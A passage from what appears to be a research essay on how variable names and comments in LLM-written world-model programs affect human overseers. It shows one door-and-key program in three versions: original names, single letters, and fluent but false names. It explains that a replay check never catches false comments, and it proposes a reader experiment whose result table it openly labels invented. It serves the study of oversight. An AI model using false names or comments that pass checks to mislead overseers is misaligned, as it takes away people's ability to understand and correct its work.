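The code is now right, but the comment is wrong. The replay check passes, so nothing prompts the system to send the program back to the LLM. An overseer who reads only the comment will believe that the robot needs the key. The LLM may make the same mistake when it writes the next patch.

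Some published programs already contain comments that don't match the code. In WorldCoder's Minigrid program, for example, one comment describes a check for obstacles, but the code under it checks nothing. No published study seems to have counted such comments in world models or tracked them through repeated patches.

### One program with three sets of names

The second half of the door program is enough to show what names do. At this point, `target` is the cell that the agent would enter, and the program has already ruled out walls. With the original names, the code reads:

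```python
    # A locked door opens only for an agent that holds the key.
    if target == state["door"] and state["locked"]:
        if not state["has_key"]:
            return next_state
        next_state["locked"] = False
    next_state["agent"] = target
    if target == state["key"]:
        next_state["has_key"] = True
        next_state["key"] = None
    return next_state
```

In the next version, single letters replace the names, and the comment is gone:

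```python
    if t == s["c"] and s["d"]:
        if not s["e"]:
            return n
        n["d"] = False
    n["a"] = t
    if t == s["f"]:
        n["e"] = True
        n["f"] = None
    return n
```

The last version has fluent names and a fluent comment, but they are false:

```python
    # The exit is open, so an agent that isn't hurt can leave through it.
    if target == state["exit"] and state["open"]:
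        if not state["hurt"]:
            return next_state
        next_state["open"] = False
    next_state["agent"] = target
    if target == state["trap"]:
        next_state["hurt"] = True
        next_state["trap"] = None
    return next_state
```

All three versions do the same thing. If the agent walks into the locked door without the key, the original version returns the state unchanged. So does the version with letters, where `d` is true and `e` is false. In the version with false names, `open` is true and `hurt` is false, so the agent stays in place even though the name `open` suggests that the exit is open.

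The three versions also agree on the other 27 combinations of state and action in the corridor, so they all pass the same replay check once the entries in the recordings are renamed to match each version. Renaming is unnecessary for an ARC-AGI-3 agent, because the check there compares screens and the agent can name the entries of its state as it likes.

The versions look very different to an overseer. One who trusts the false names would expect the agent to walk straight through the exit and avoid the trap. But the planner sends the agent into the "trap" first, because that cell holds the key. The overseer might stop the agent while it is doing the right thing.

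A patient reader can work out how the version with letters behaves without being misled. Something at `c` blocks the agent while `d` is true, unless `e` is true, and `e` becomes true when the agent reaches `f`. That is the whole rule for the door, but the reader can't tell it is about a door, because a fire that the agent can put out with a bucket of water would have the same structure.

### A test that would separate the explanations

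Each reader would predict next states from only one version of each program, because someone who has understood the original would recognize the others. Researchers would use several programs so that every reader worked with all three kinds of names. Readers' accuracy with neutral names would then measure how much the program's structure contributes to readability.

In the corridor, 18 of the 28 combinations leave the state unchanged, so a reader who always answers "nothing changes" would be right 64 percent of the time. The test should include more questions where something changes, and a separate group should answer without seeing the program, to measure how accurate guessing is.

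These results for two programs are invented:

| Condition | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 25% | 25% |
| Original names | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral names | 80% | 40% |
| False names | 70% | 15% |

The share of the readers' understanding that survives without the names is

share from structure = (neutral − no program) / (original − no program)

For program A, this is (80 − 25) / (90 − 25) = 55/65, or about 85 percent. For program B, it is 15/65, or about 23 percent. The two programs seem equally easy to understand with the original names, but most of what readers understand about program B comes from its names.

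With false names, readers of program A lose another 10 points, so some of them trusted a name over the code. Readers of program B fall to 15 percent, below the group that never saw the program, which would mean the names led many of them to specific wrong answers.

Researchers should also record how long people take. In the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, developers still found the errors when the names were letters, but took longer. If researchers measured only accuracy, neutral names could therefore look harmless even when the delay was too long for an overseer with many programs to check.

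The test needs another program to separate the effect of good names from that of familiar ideas. Suppose a game has a door that opens only when the agent doesn't have the key. Removing `not` from `if not state["has_key"]:` gives the right program for this game, and with a corrected comment its text is as accurate as the original's. If readers predict this program's behavior much less accurately than the ordinary door program's, their knowledge of ordinary doors helped them predict the ordinary one. The students in the experiment by Zi and colleagues, who often predicted what a function was meant to do, would probably find this version hard.

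The experiment by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen comes close to this test, but it used general programming functions, and the students did badly even with the original names. A version for world models should also include longer programs. A reader can remember what six letters stand for in a short function, but probably not hundreds, so the share of readability that comes from structure may shrink as a program grows. Researchers could cheaply run a first version on LLMs, using new games so that the models can't answer from memory.

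### Accurate names need a check

Nothing in these experiments suggests that agents should stop choosing good names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* also argues that neither people nor models should ignore names, and that the problem arises when a name conflicts with the rest of the evidence. In the door program, the names connect the code to the game. An overseer who sees a robot stop at a door can go straight to `state["door"]`, but if the variable were called `c`, they would need to compare positions to find out that it is the door. The names also help a reader notice missing rules, because someone who knows that a branch is about a door can ask whether the door ever closes again.

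Names and comments help readers only if they are accurate. A replay check doesn't test their accuracy because they don't affect predictions, so a false comment can remain after any number of repairs.

*Larger Is Not Always Better* (2025) detects outdated comments by looking at changes to the code, and it cites a 2018 method for the same problem. *CASCADE* (2026) instead generates tests to find places where the code doesn't do what the documentation describes. That approach should suit world models, because many of their comments describe what happens next.

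For example, the comment in the original door program can be tested by placing the agent next to the locked door without the key and moving it into the door. If the comment is right, the agent should stay where it is, and it does. The comment in the false version can be tested by placing an unhurt agent next to the open exit and moving it into the exit. The agent should end up in the exit, but the program leaves it where it was, so the test fails, although the replay check revealed no problem. Testing comments this way would also expose the outdated one about the key once the door opens after ten moves.

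An LLM could write these tests, but it should see the comment and the names of the state's entries, not the code. Otherwise it might fit the test to what the code does. Asking an LLM to read the program and judge whether its comments are true is riskier, since the LLMs in *CodeCrash* often followed comments that contradicted the code.

A name like `hurt` isn't a claim that software can test. The system could require an English sentence describing each entry in the state, as Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 do for each new predicate. "`hurt` becomes true when the agent steps on a trap" can be turned into a test, but the program here would pass it because it uses the false names consistently. Software can check that the description matches the code, but an overseer who knows the game would still have to notice that it has no traps.

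An overseer could first read an important branch, such as the one that ends an episode, with neutral names, predict what it does, and then look at the original. In the experiment by Avidan and Feitelson, developers who started with letters in place of names avoided the mistakes that misleading names caused. They took longer on most functions, so an overseer could do this for a few branches but not for thousands of lines.
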